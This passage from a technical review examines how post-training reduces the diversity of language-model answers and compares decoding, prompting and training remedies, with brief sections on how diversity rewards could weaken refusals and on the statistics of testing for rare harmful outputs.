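Suppose post-training has sharpened a model's probabilities for the four suits from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 64, 27, 8 and 1%. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 3 would restore the old proportions exactly. But temperature also raises every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens that make no sense as an answer, each with a probability of one in a billion. (The figures are invented.)

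| Temperature | hearts | spades | diamonds | clubs | all nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 29% | 13% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 9% | 3% | 48% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 96% |

At temperature 3 the suits are back in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, but 96% of the draws are nonsense. Longer answers break down at lower temperatures. If every token had the 3.5% chance of being nonsense shown in the second row, only about 3% of 100-token answers would contain no nonsense. The temperature at which answers break down depends on the model and the prompt.

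Smaller increases in temperature can be worthwhile. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, drew eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 100 handwritten *NoveltyBench* prompts. Raising the temperature from the recommended 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average number of distinct answers from 4.7 to 5.6 and also raised the utility score. Jain and colleagues tested temperatures up to the permitted maximum. On prompts with several correct answers, five samples at higher temperatures still contained only two or three different answers. On questions with a single correct answer, a higher temperature produced more wrong answers.

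Raising top-p can only bring back answers that top-p had removed. At a top-p of 0.9, the narrowed model can produce only hearts and spades, which together have 91% of the probability. At 1.0 it can produce all four suits, but clubs still comes up once in a hundred tries.

### Min-p and the dispute over it

Min-p is a decoding method that sets its cutoff as a fraction of the most probable token's probability. With min-p at 0.1, the decoder drops every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, then rescales the remaining probabilities. If a model gives Paris a probability of 98%, the cutoff is 9.8% and only Paris remains. The cutoff falls to 4% if the model gives the four card suits 40, 30, 20 and 10%, so all four remain.

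Min-p should make high temperatures usable, but the result depends on whether the decoder applies min-p or the temperature first. If it applies a temperature of 3 first, clubs is a quarter as likely as hearts and min-p keeps it, while each nonsense token is about a thousandth as likely as hearts and is removed. The model then names the suits with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, as it did before the sharpening. If the decoder applies min-p first, clubs is only 1/64 as likely as hearts, so min-p removes it before the temperature can raise its probability, and the final probabilities are 44, 33, 22 and 0%. Top-p works poorly in either order here. After a temperature of 3, the suits hold only 4% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 would keep tens of thousands of nonsense tokens.

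Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 and claimed that it produced better and more diverse text than older methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't support the claim. The human ratings had compared three methods, but the original paper left out a third of the data, the scores for plain sampling with no cutoff. The original analysis also pooled all the conditions into one test, although the claim was that min-p did better in every condition.

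The reanalysis ran twelve tests on the setting that Nguyen and colleagues had said to focus on. Five favoured min-p at the 5% significance level, and one still did after correcting for the number of tests. That test compared the quality of text from min-p and plain sampling at temperature 3, where the card example predicts the largest benefit. The average difference favoured min-p in all twelve tests, so the ratings don't prove that it has no effect, but they also don't show that it is consistently better.

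Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study, in which they applied the temperature before the cutoff. Min-p beat the other methods at some high temperatures, but people rated both the quality and the diversity of its text lower there than in its best conditions at lower temperatures. A user who wants the best text would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p has no clear advantage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch also tried four decoding methods on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others when each method had the same number of chances to find good settings. This result is weak evidence about jokes, but the original paper had used the same test to support min-p. Overall, min-p can protect text from a very high temperature, but nobody has shown that this gives more good variety than ordinary settings do.

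### Which models allow these settings

Anyone who runs an open model can choose the temperature, top-p and min-p. Commercial providers decide which settings users can change for each model. In 2025, Jain and colleagues could set the temperature from 0 to 2 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0 to 1 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Also in 2025, Misaki and Akiba could not set the temperature for OpenAI's o4-mini. They describe temperature as fixed for recent reasoning models, citing OpenAI's documents on GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini.

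Those models are no longer the newest, and a new release can change the rules, so a developer should check the documentation for the exact model version. A developer can also compare twenty answers to an open prompt at the lowest permitted temperature with twenty at the highest. If both sets are equally varied, the setting probably has no useful effect for that prompt. Prompting works whether or not the provider offers the settings.

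### Rewording the request

The simplest change to a prompt is to ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompts from their reanalysis, with the same 12 topics and 15 models. In four separate versions, they added the word "creative", told the model to avoid clichés, suggested an unexpected source of inspiration, and cast the model as a poet known for startling images. In the fifth, they told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

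All five prompts increased variety on most embedding measures, and the poet prompt worked best. It raised the *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread across, from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. Longer answers don't explain this, since the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

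The effect on ideas was less clear. When a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers it could classify to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the sorting model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to around 40%, so the count may have missed new ideas, or the answers may have become harder to understand. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the answers.

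### Asking for a list, or for another

Repeated separate requests are useful for measuring variety, but they are a poor way to get varied answers from a model with a narrow distribution, because the model generates each answer without access to the previous ones. Asking for a list, or for "another" in the same conversation, keeps the earlier answers in the model's context.

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent samples, lists and step-by-step requests with equal budgets. Lists and step-by-step requests gave more varied answers than independent samples, at comparable quality. A list usually takes less computation than step-by-step requests, which make the model process its earlier answers again. If a user asks for another answer nine times and each answer has 200 tokens, the model has to process 9,000 tokens of its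 own earlier answers in total. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues noticed that quality falls when a model writes too many candidates in one reply, and they mostly used five.

Both methods create variety within one conversation but don't guarantee it between users. A product that shows each user one joke should pick it at random from the list, because the first is likely to be the most typical. If the model writes the same five jokes every time, picking at random gives at most five effective answers, and getting more requires lists that differ between calls.

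### Giving the model a random string

Misaki and Akiba found a way to vary a model's answers across separate requests without showing the model its earlier answers. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to choose. To pick a suit, for example, a model could write "k7Q", add up the standard character codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), divide by four, and use the remainder. The remainder is 3, which gives the fourth suit if the suits are numbered from 0.

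This works even though models are bad at writing random strings, because adding many slightly biased characters evens out the bias. *Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. Suppose there are three options and the remainder from each character is 0.25 away from an even split. If the characters are independent, Misaki and Akiba's bound puts the remainder from the sum of ten characters less than 0.001 away. Characters that a model writes in sequence aren't fully independent, but a second result in the paper covers strings with some dependence if the model uses a more elaborate calculation.

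The random-string method greatly reduced error when the prompt specified the odds. When GPT-4o was asked to answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, its error score was the same as if it had answered tails in all 1,000 trials. Using the random string cut the error by 92%, but it was still about five times that of an ordinary random number generator. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the generator on most of the tests.

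On *NoveltyBench*, the random string raised DeepSeek-R1's distinct answers from 4.7 to 6.2 out of eight. For creative prompts, the model often built a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details. Raising the temperature to 1.0 instead gave 5.6 distinct answers but a slightly higher utility score (6.03 against 5.92), so the extra reasoning produced more variety than the higher temperature did, but not a better overall result for the imagined user.

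Small models may fail at the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba put the limit at roughly 8 billion parameters. A model can also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings the bias back. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had much less success with prompting and decoding on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is well below that limit, and the best method that needed no training removed only 19% of the error.

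### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a prompting method they call *verbalized sampling*. The prompt instructs the model to write five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. Another version asks for responses from the tail of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. A program or the user then draws one of the five, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

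The argument for asking a model for several answers with their probabilities builds on an account of typicality bias, in which training pushes a model towards the most typical reply to each prompt. When a user asks for a joke about coffee, the most typical reply is one familiar joke. When a user asks for five jokes, it is a list of related jokes, with no indication of how common each should be. When a user asks for jokes with probabilities, it is a distribution, which may resemble the one the model learned before post-training. A model can then strongly favour one reply and still produce varied answers, because that reply contains several.

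This explains how the method could work if the model's most likely description of the distribution is a good one. The experiments only partly test this assumption.

#### Results in creative writing

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. Measured by embedding distance, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from separate requests. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

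| Task | Separate requests | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, and adding probabilities helped little. For stories, a list alone did almost nothing, but the full method, with probabilities, helped. A developer should try a plain list first and add probabilities only if they help with the task.

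The gain in variety was 1.5 to 2 times as large for the bigger models as for the smaller ones. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less in the bigger models. Versions that asked the model to reason first, or to produce further batches in the same conversation, avoided the drop and improved quality in the bigger models. A language model scored the quality, so these results need to be checked by human readers before anyone relies on them.

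Another experiment measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's poems scored 45.4%. After preference training, poems from separate requests scored 10.8%, or 23.8% of the base model's level, while those from verbalized sampling scored about 30%, or 66.8% of it. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered much of the measured diversity, but not necessarily the same poems, since two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common.

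#### Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

The best evidence that these stated probabilities are meaningful comes from a test on US states. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave a probability for each state, its average over ten trials had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the frequency of the states' names in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. Pinsker's inequality implies that the two distributions differ by at most about 25 percentage points in the total probability of any group of states. That is a loose guarantee, but answers from separate requests matched the RedPajama frequencies much less closely, because the models kept answering California and Texas.

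Matching a text collection isn't always the right aim. Someone who asks for a random US state wants each to have a 2% chance, but people write about California far more often than about Wyoming. *Calibrated* could mean that a stated probability matches an answer's frequency in training text, its frequency among people, or how often the model gives it when a user asks directly, and these can all differ.

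*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes the additional calibration checks in the verbalized sampling paper as correlations between stated probabilities and text frequencies for states, countries and programming languages. A correlation can be high even when the stated probabilities are far from the true frequencies. For example, if the true frequencies are 40, 30, 20 and 10% and a model gives 28, 26, 24 and 22%, the correlation is perfect.

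A model's stated probabilities often don't match its behaviour. Arabi and colleagues described a coin to Qwen2.5-1.5B that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For five of six common families of distributions, the same model correctly named the family and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets. But the prompts described those distributions, so the model only had to recognise them. It's harder to describe how often people name each state, or how funny they find each joke.

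*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities that models state with those estimated from repeated answers, and found that which was better calibrated depended on the model. The estimates from repeated answers were better for GPT-4.1-mini, while the stated probabilities were better for the newer GPT-5.4-nano.

A joke or a story has no true frequency to compare with the probability a model states, so that probability is best treated as a way to request more or less typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that answers became more varied as they lowered the maximum probability set in the prompt. A developer can then draw from the five answers with equal chances and ignore the stated probabilities. If the program uses them as weights, it should first rescale them to add up to one.

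### Telling the model what should differ

When a prompt has only one right answer, general requests for "different" answers lead models to invent a second. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues use *task-anchored sampling*, in which the model first assigns the prompt to one of their eight categories and then receives an instruction for that category. For a mathematics problem, they tell the model that there is one correct answer but several ways to reach it, and ask for a different method each time. For creative writing, they ask for changes in tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure.

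They tested this on 300 prompts with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collecting five answers to each. On questions with one correct answer, the task-anchored instructions produced only one distinct answer, as they should. On mathematics problems, they produced two or three methods, while the general instructions and higher temperatures had little effect. The task-anchored instructions also increased variety in creative writing, advice and encyclopaedia questions. Scores from a checklist written for each prompt showed no significant loss of quality.

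The same three models wrote the answers and judged how different they were, using the definitions of difference that the instructions had given. This makes a good score easier to get. On pairs of answers that people had also labelled, the models agreed with people 79% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

A high count of different answers is also the wrong goal when a prompt asks for random choices. Both kinds of instruction produced nearly five different answers out of five on such prompts. But five rolls of a fair six-sided die show only 3.6 different faces on average, and all five differ 9% of the time. A model that never repeats a face is avoiding its earlier answers, which is useful for brainstorming but doesn't simulate a fair die.

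### How much can be done without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the loss of diversity on their own, because training has built the loss into the model. The only such change in their main experiments was making the Olmo 3 reasoning models answer without reasoning, so those experiments didn't test prompts that ask for variety.

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from their test of min-p that the remedy had to come from training. With temperature at 2 and min-p at 0.1, fewer pairs of answers were nearly identical, but most were still very similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that one decoding method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, that Jiang and colleagues tested no training remedy, and that no one had shown that min-p increases diversity. Their rewording experiment adds a counterexample. Jiang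 and colleagues' revised paper still favors training, arguing that users shouldn't have to choose and configure a method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reply that a provider can put the instruction in its standing prompt, so users never see it.

Most of these claims are compatible. Training can narrow a model's default answers while leaving other answers available to a prompt that asks for them. Dierking and colleagues describe this as the difference between default collapse and steerability loss. The Tulu 3 results are consistent with this, since a different prompt nearly tripled the same trained model's diversity score but left it a third below the base model's.

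Changes made at the time of use can substantially increase variety, but it remains plausible that prompting can't restore everything training removed. Two tests would help settle this. One is to run verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, where the loss of variety at each training stage is already known. The other is to have people count the ideas in answers to reworded prompts, since rewording clearly increases variety as measured by embeddings, but it's uncertain whether it produces more ideas.

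### Choosing a method

An ordinary program, rather than the language model, should make random selections from known options, because it can draw from any stated distribution exactly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that language models have no equally reliable way to do this. If the options aren't known in advance, the model can list them and the program can draw one. The random-string prompt is a reasonable substitute when a capable model can't use outside tools.

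For brainstorming, a good start is to ask the model for a plain list of about five answers and specify how they should differ. If that gives too little variety, the next step is verbalized sampling with a low cap on each answer's probability, repeated over several calls, after which someone removes the duplicates. Either method can be combined with a moderate temperature.

Simulating a survey requires the right proportions as well as variety. A researcher can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option, then use a program to draw answers from those percentages. This avoids the mismatch between the percentages models state and the answers they sample, but the percentages still need checking against real responses, at least for some of the questions. In one encouraging test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play people asked to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling,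 GPT-4.1 matched the real distribution of donations about as well as a smaller model trained on the real conversations, though it still wrote in more complicated language than people do.

When a factual question has one answer, asking for variety makes mistakes more likely, so the prompt should ask only for the answer. When several answers are correct, asking for a list works better than raising the temperature. When the method matters, as in teaching mathematics, the task-anchored instruction lets the explanation vary without changing the answer.

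## Training a model to keep its variety

Retraining a model takes far more work than rewording a prompt, but it can change the answers people get when they don't ask for variety. Developers can change the pairs of answers in preference training, the reward in reinforcement learning, the text that comes before an answer, or the examples the model imitates.

### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced DivPO, which changes only how developers choose the pairs for DPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a threshold separates good answers from poor ones. The pair consists of the good answer that differs most from the other good ones, which is preferred, and the poor answer that differs least from the rest, which is rejected.

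Suppose the good answers to a request for a joke are four versions of a pun about coffee and one joke about a plumber. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would probably yield a pun, whereas DivPO picks the plumber joke. DivPO never prefers an answer below the threshold, so it won't pick a poor joke just because it is strange.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data, classes DivPO as a filter on answers the model has already written. Because it is a filter, DivPO is easy to add to existing DPO training, but it can select a rare answer only if the model has written one.

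### Rewarding answers that are good and different

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include variety in the reward. Their method, diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING), builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage (a reward above the group's average) more likely and the others less likely.

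DARLING uses a classifier to decide which answers in the group mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

Suppose a model writes four jokes. Three are near-duplicates with a quality of 0.8, and the fourth is strange and barely a joke, with a quality of 0.3. Each copy differs from one of the three other answers, so its diversity is 1/3. The strange joke differs from all three and scores 1. (The qualities are invented.)

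| Reward | Each copy | Strange joke | Advantage of the strange joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.375 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.025 |
| Quality + diversity | 1.13 | 1.30 | +0.125 |
| Quality + diversity, with diversity counted only if quality is at least 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.30 | −0.625 |

Diversity rewards are meant for answers that are both new and nearly as good as the others. If the fourth joke were new and scored 0.75 for quality, training on quality alone would still make it slightly less likely. Multiplying quality by diversity would give it a reward of 0.75, against 0.27 for each copy, so training would strongly favour it.

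The same rule rewards the wrong answer in the case of the strange joke. Li and colleagues multiply the scores because adding them can let one dominate when their scales differ, but multiplying doesn't fully prevent this. The strange joke earns a higher reward than the copies whenever its quality is more than a third of theirs. In a group of eight, the size Li and colleagues used, the threshold would be only a seventh if the other seven jokes were copies.

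The strange joke's advantage is only 0.025, but standard GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Dividing would raise it to 1.73, the same advantage that a brilliant fourth joke would get. Li and colleagues left out the division because it amplifies noise in the rewards.

The last row of the table shows how a quality threshold prevents this. The strange joke gets no bonus for being different, while a new joke scoring 0.75 would still get the full bonus. The threshold relies on the reward model's quality score, so an odd answer that the model overrates still passes.

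#### What diversity-aware training achieved

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They measured variety with *NoveltyBench*'s count of distinct answers, and quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's replies with reference replies.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
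| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

For the smaller model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety, while DivPO prevented part of it. For the larger one, DARLING added variety. Li and colleagues also report that models trained with DARLING solved more competition mathematics problems than those trained with GRPO, both on the first attempt and within several attempts.

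The variety scores have a weakness because the reward used a classifier trained on the same human labels as *NoveltyBench*'s scoring classifier. Training therefore partly optimised the model for the benchmark's own measure of difference.

One of the printed examples shows other side effects. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and adds that they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it answers Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long justification that the user had asked it to leave out. The main comparisons use judges' overall preferences and don't separately test precise instruction following, factual accuracy or refusals.

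#### Dividing by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, to cancel the larger push that training gives common answers. In the joke example, each copy of the common joke would get 0.8/0.75 = 1.07 and the strange joke would get 0.3/0.25 = 1.20, so the strange joke again gets the higher reward.

This is because the method trains the model to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. If one joke is worth 0.8 and another 0.3, their target probabilities are 73% and 27%. But if there is one good joke worth 0.8 and a hundred different poor ones worth 0.3 each, the poor ones together have a target probability of 97%. The method therefore suits tasks where wrong answers earn no reward or almost none.

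In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse on hypothesis-finding puzzles and molecule design, with performance at least as good as the baseline's. These results don't show how the method affects an assistant's instruction following, factual accuracy or refusals.

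### Tying variety to a numbered role

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a model to vary its answers according to a line in its standing instructions, such as "You are role 1". The six roles have no descriptions. During training, the model answers each prompt once in every role, and each answer can earn a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five. Three copies of a pun would therefore earn almost no bonus. Without a role line, the model answers in a standard mode.

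An answer earns the bonus only if its quality reaches a threshold τ, which depends on the prompt. To set it, the original model answers the prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

Here *s*min, *s*max and *s̄* are the lowest, highest and average scores, and α controls how strict the threshold is. If the scores run from 0.4 to 0.8 with an average of 0.6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Separate penalties discourage extra length, switching languages and leaking the role label, because these can make answers look different without making them more useful.

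An experiment with Qwen3-8B shows what happens without the threshold. When the researchers simply added quality and diversity, with a weight of 10 on diversity, the mean embedding distance reached 0.976, close to the score for completely unrelated texts. Accuracy on general tests with a role line fell to 5.7%. MoDA with the threshold reached a distance of 0.257 and an accuracy of 71.6%. (The main experiment gives MoDA a distance of 0.482 on the same prompts, perhaps because it trained for twice as long.)

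The main comparison used four open-ended tasks: answering general user queries, *NoveltyBench*, proposing hypotheses from data, and proposing future research papers. It also used seven general tests, including IFEval for following precise instructions and TruthfulQA for avoiding common falsehoods. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The DARLING row uses Li and colleagues' recipe of 10,000 real user prompts.

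| Training | Average embedding distance | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.164 | 78.4% | 22.2% | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 77.3% | 37.7% | 66.2% |
| DARLING | 0.229 | 73.0% | 43.2% | 62.7% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 76.9% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

In the MoDA comparison, MoDA added the most variety and only slightly reduced instruction following. DivPO produced more variety than DARLING, the reverse of Li and colleagues' result. In each paper, the team's own method ranked first. The MoDA team also gave every model a role line when measuring variety, although only MoDA had been trained with one.

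The large gains in accuracy also call for caution, because some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. The starting Llama model in the same paper scored 16% on MMLU and 6% on GPQA, multiple-choice tests on which guessing among four options would give 25%. Those scores suggest that the starting models often failed to answer in the expected format. Factual accuracy also did not always rise. GLM-4-9B, another model trained with MoDA, fell from 44.8% to 34.5% on TruthfulQA.

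The added variety may not always be useful. With reasoning switched on, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's embedding distance on general user queries from 0.136 to 0.909, nearly as high as in the runs where accuracy collapsed. For those queries, the paper lists the model's accuracy on the general tests instead of scoring the quality of the answers. On *NoveltyBench*, where it does score the answers, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the task was to propose research papers, MoDA added hardly any variety with reasoning off, and quality fell slightly.

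One printed example is a request for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The original model gives *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles give six different books. These answers are more varied, but perhaps not in the way a reader would want, because four of the titles are similar: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

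### Choosing the subject before writing the answer

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Post-training should improve the writing, but it often also teaches the model the narrow range of subjects in the training examples.

The method starts in pretraining. Another language model labels each section of a document with tags for features such as topic, location and people, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. In supervised fine-tuning, every example contains a prompt, tags and a reply, but the model gets almost no training signal from the tags. It therefore learns to write a good reply for given tags, while still choosing tags much as it did before fine-tuning. When someone uses the model, it writes tags and then a reply, and software can hide the tags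 from the user.

In symbols, with *x* for the prompt, *z* for the tags and *y* for the reply, the method aims for

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q^{*}(y \mid x,z)$$

*R* is the distribution over tags from pretraining, and *Q*\* is the way of replying learned in post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces both.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They had the largest write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of features such as location and genre. Entropy was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 8.30 for the tagged model, which therefore avoided about 85% of the drop.

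The model's average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. At the same quality rating from a language model, its stories were also more varied. But the models were small, and one printed story drifts from soaring crime to a decline in the medical field within a sentence. The main tests don't cover refusals or following instructions precisely.

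A second experiment restricted the training stories to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's stories were more varied when the training stories covered more topics. The number of topics had much less effect on the tagged model, which supports the explanation that tags keep narrow training examples from limiting the model's choice of subject.

The main drawback is that the method needs tagged pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added tags to the 1B model only during fine-tuning, the entropy was 7.06, closer to the 6.64 of ordinary fine-tuning than to the 7.67 of the full method. A developer therefore can't get most of the benefit by adding tags to a model already pretrained without them.

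### Learning a distribution from examples

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach a model the distribution a developer wants if the developer has many samples from it. The training loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each example's answer. If people asked to name a suit say hearts 40% of the time and the other three suits 30, 20 and 10% of the time, a model with the same probabilities has an average loss of 1.28, the lowest possible. A model that gives hearts 97% and each other suit 1% has a loss of 2.78, even though hearts is the best single guess.

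In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use this to teach matching as a general skill. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including one person's survey answers, random numbers and poems in a given form. Each training text contains many examples in random order, usually after a description of the task, and the model trains only on predicting the outputs. When there is a description, the model predicts the first output from that alone, so the safest prediction covers the whole range of answers. It can then adjust later predictions to the examples it has seen. A fifth of the texts have no description, so the model must learn from the examples alone.

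The trained models started as base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and were tested on data sources left out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, they had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten.

The gap with ordinary assistants is larger. When Gemma predicted one person's answers to the World Values Survey, the loss was 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning, 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the standard assistant version. All three were between 40 and 43% accurate, but the assistant version was far too confident in its predictions.

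Sorensen and colleagues report that the method also often produces a wider range of valid outputs and matches target distributions better on new datasets. But the training uses descriptions and examples instead of conversations, so the resulting model isn't ready to use as a chat assistant. The experiments on adapting to examples don't test ordinary chat instructions, factual accuracy or refusals.

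Skobelev and colleagues instead fine-tune a model on answers from the population it should match. They use the collision probability to check the result, but the training loss doesn't include it. They fine-tuned the models on human solutions to the programming problems as well as on survey answers. Training on the solutions brought the similarity between programs closer to the human level for all four models, which meant more variety for the Gemma models and less for the Qwen models.

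This is probably the simplest choice when a developer has thousands of suitable human answers. It is less useful for a general assistant, because nobody has such a sample for every prompt. The main experiments measure variety and fit to the target, but don't test whether the models still follow other instructions, state facts correctly or refuse harmful requests.

### The missing test of refusals

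A diversity reward could weaken refusals, which none of the comparisons above measures. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request eight times, with seven refusals and one harmful reply. The harmful reply gets the highest diversity score because it is the most unusual. If each refusal has a quality of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.2, multiplying quality by diversity gives each refusal 0.13 and the harmful reply 0.20, so training would make the harmful reply more likely.

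MoDA's threshold would usually help, but its level depends on the original model's answers. In an invented example, four of those answers are refusals scored 0.9 and one is a harmful reply scored 0.2. With an α of 0.5, the threshold would be only 0.27, so another harmful reply scored 0.3 would pass and receive the bonus. The experiments don't show how often this happens. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that more varied outputs may include unsafe ones.

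A developer can reduce the risk by removing such prompts from the diversity training, or by rewarding only quality when training on them. A fixed minimum quality would also be safer than a threshold that drops when the original model's worst answer is worse.

### Variety by default or on request

Varying answers by default suits a model with one kind of job, such as writing stories or simulating survey respondents. Users get different answers without having to know that alternatives exist. DivPO, DARLING and fine-tuning on a target population all train a model to vary its answers by default.

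A general assistant also gets questions with one right answer, such as those about medicine doses and tax deadlines, so variety on request is usually the better choice. With MoDA, the developer's software could pick a role at random for open prompts and leave out the role line for everything else. The tags in Springer and colleagues' model work as a similar switch, although they don't propose them as one. Without tags, the 2.5B model's story entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

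The software would have to recognise open prompts, and it would make mistakes. If it failed to recognise a request for a story about a doctor as open, the user would get a more typical story. If it mistook a question about a dose for an open prompt, the user could get an answer from a role trained to differ from the other five. The second mistake is more dangerous, so unclear prompts should go to the standard mode.

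Leaving out the role line doesn't restore the original model, because the model uses the same trained weights with or without it. Average accuracy without the line rose from 62.9 to 73.2% after training, although *Forty Shades of Blue* says that leaving it out recovers the model's standard behaviour. A developer should therefore test refusals and factual accuracy without the role line as well as in every role.

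## Testing for harmful answers that appear only sometimes

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it the next time, because refusals are sampled from the output distribution like any other answer. In what Dhingra calls the safety context, this variation is a failure. A test that collects only one answer per prompt can easily miss it.

### What a clean test rules out

If a harmful answer has probability *p* each time, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* tests is

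$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is the probability of a harmful answer, the chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* tests are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 100 tests find at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, yet a million uses would produce about 100 harmful answers.

| Probability of a harmful answer | Chance of seeing one in 100 tests | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 tests | Average number in a million uses |
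|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |

A model can pass every test and still have a fairly high failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so 300 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, *n* passes in a row rule out only rates above 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes.

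These calculations assume that the tests are independent, that each has the same chance of failing, that the judge labels every answer correctly, and that the tests resemble real use. Sending one prompt 300 times at temperature 0 breaks the first assumption, because the answers are nearly identical and amount to little more than one test.

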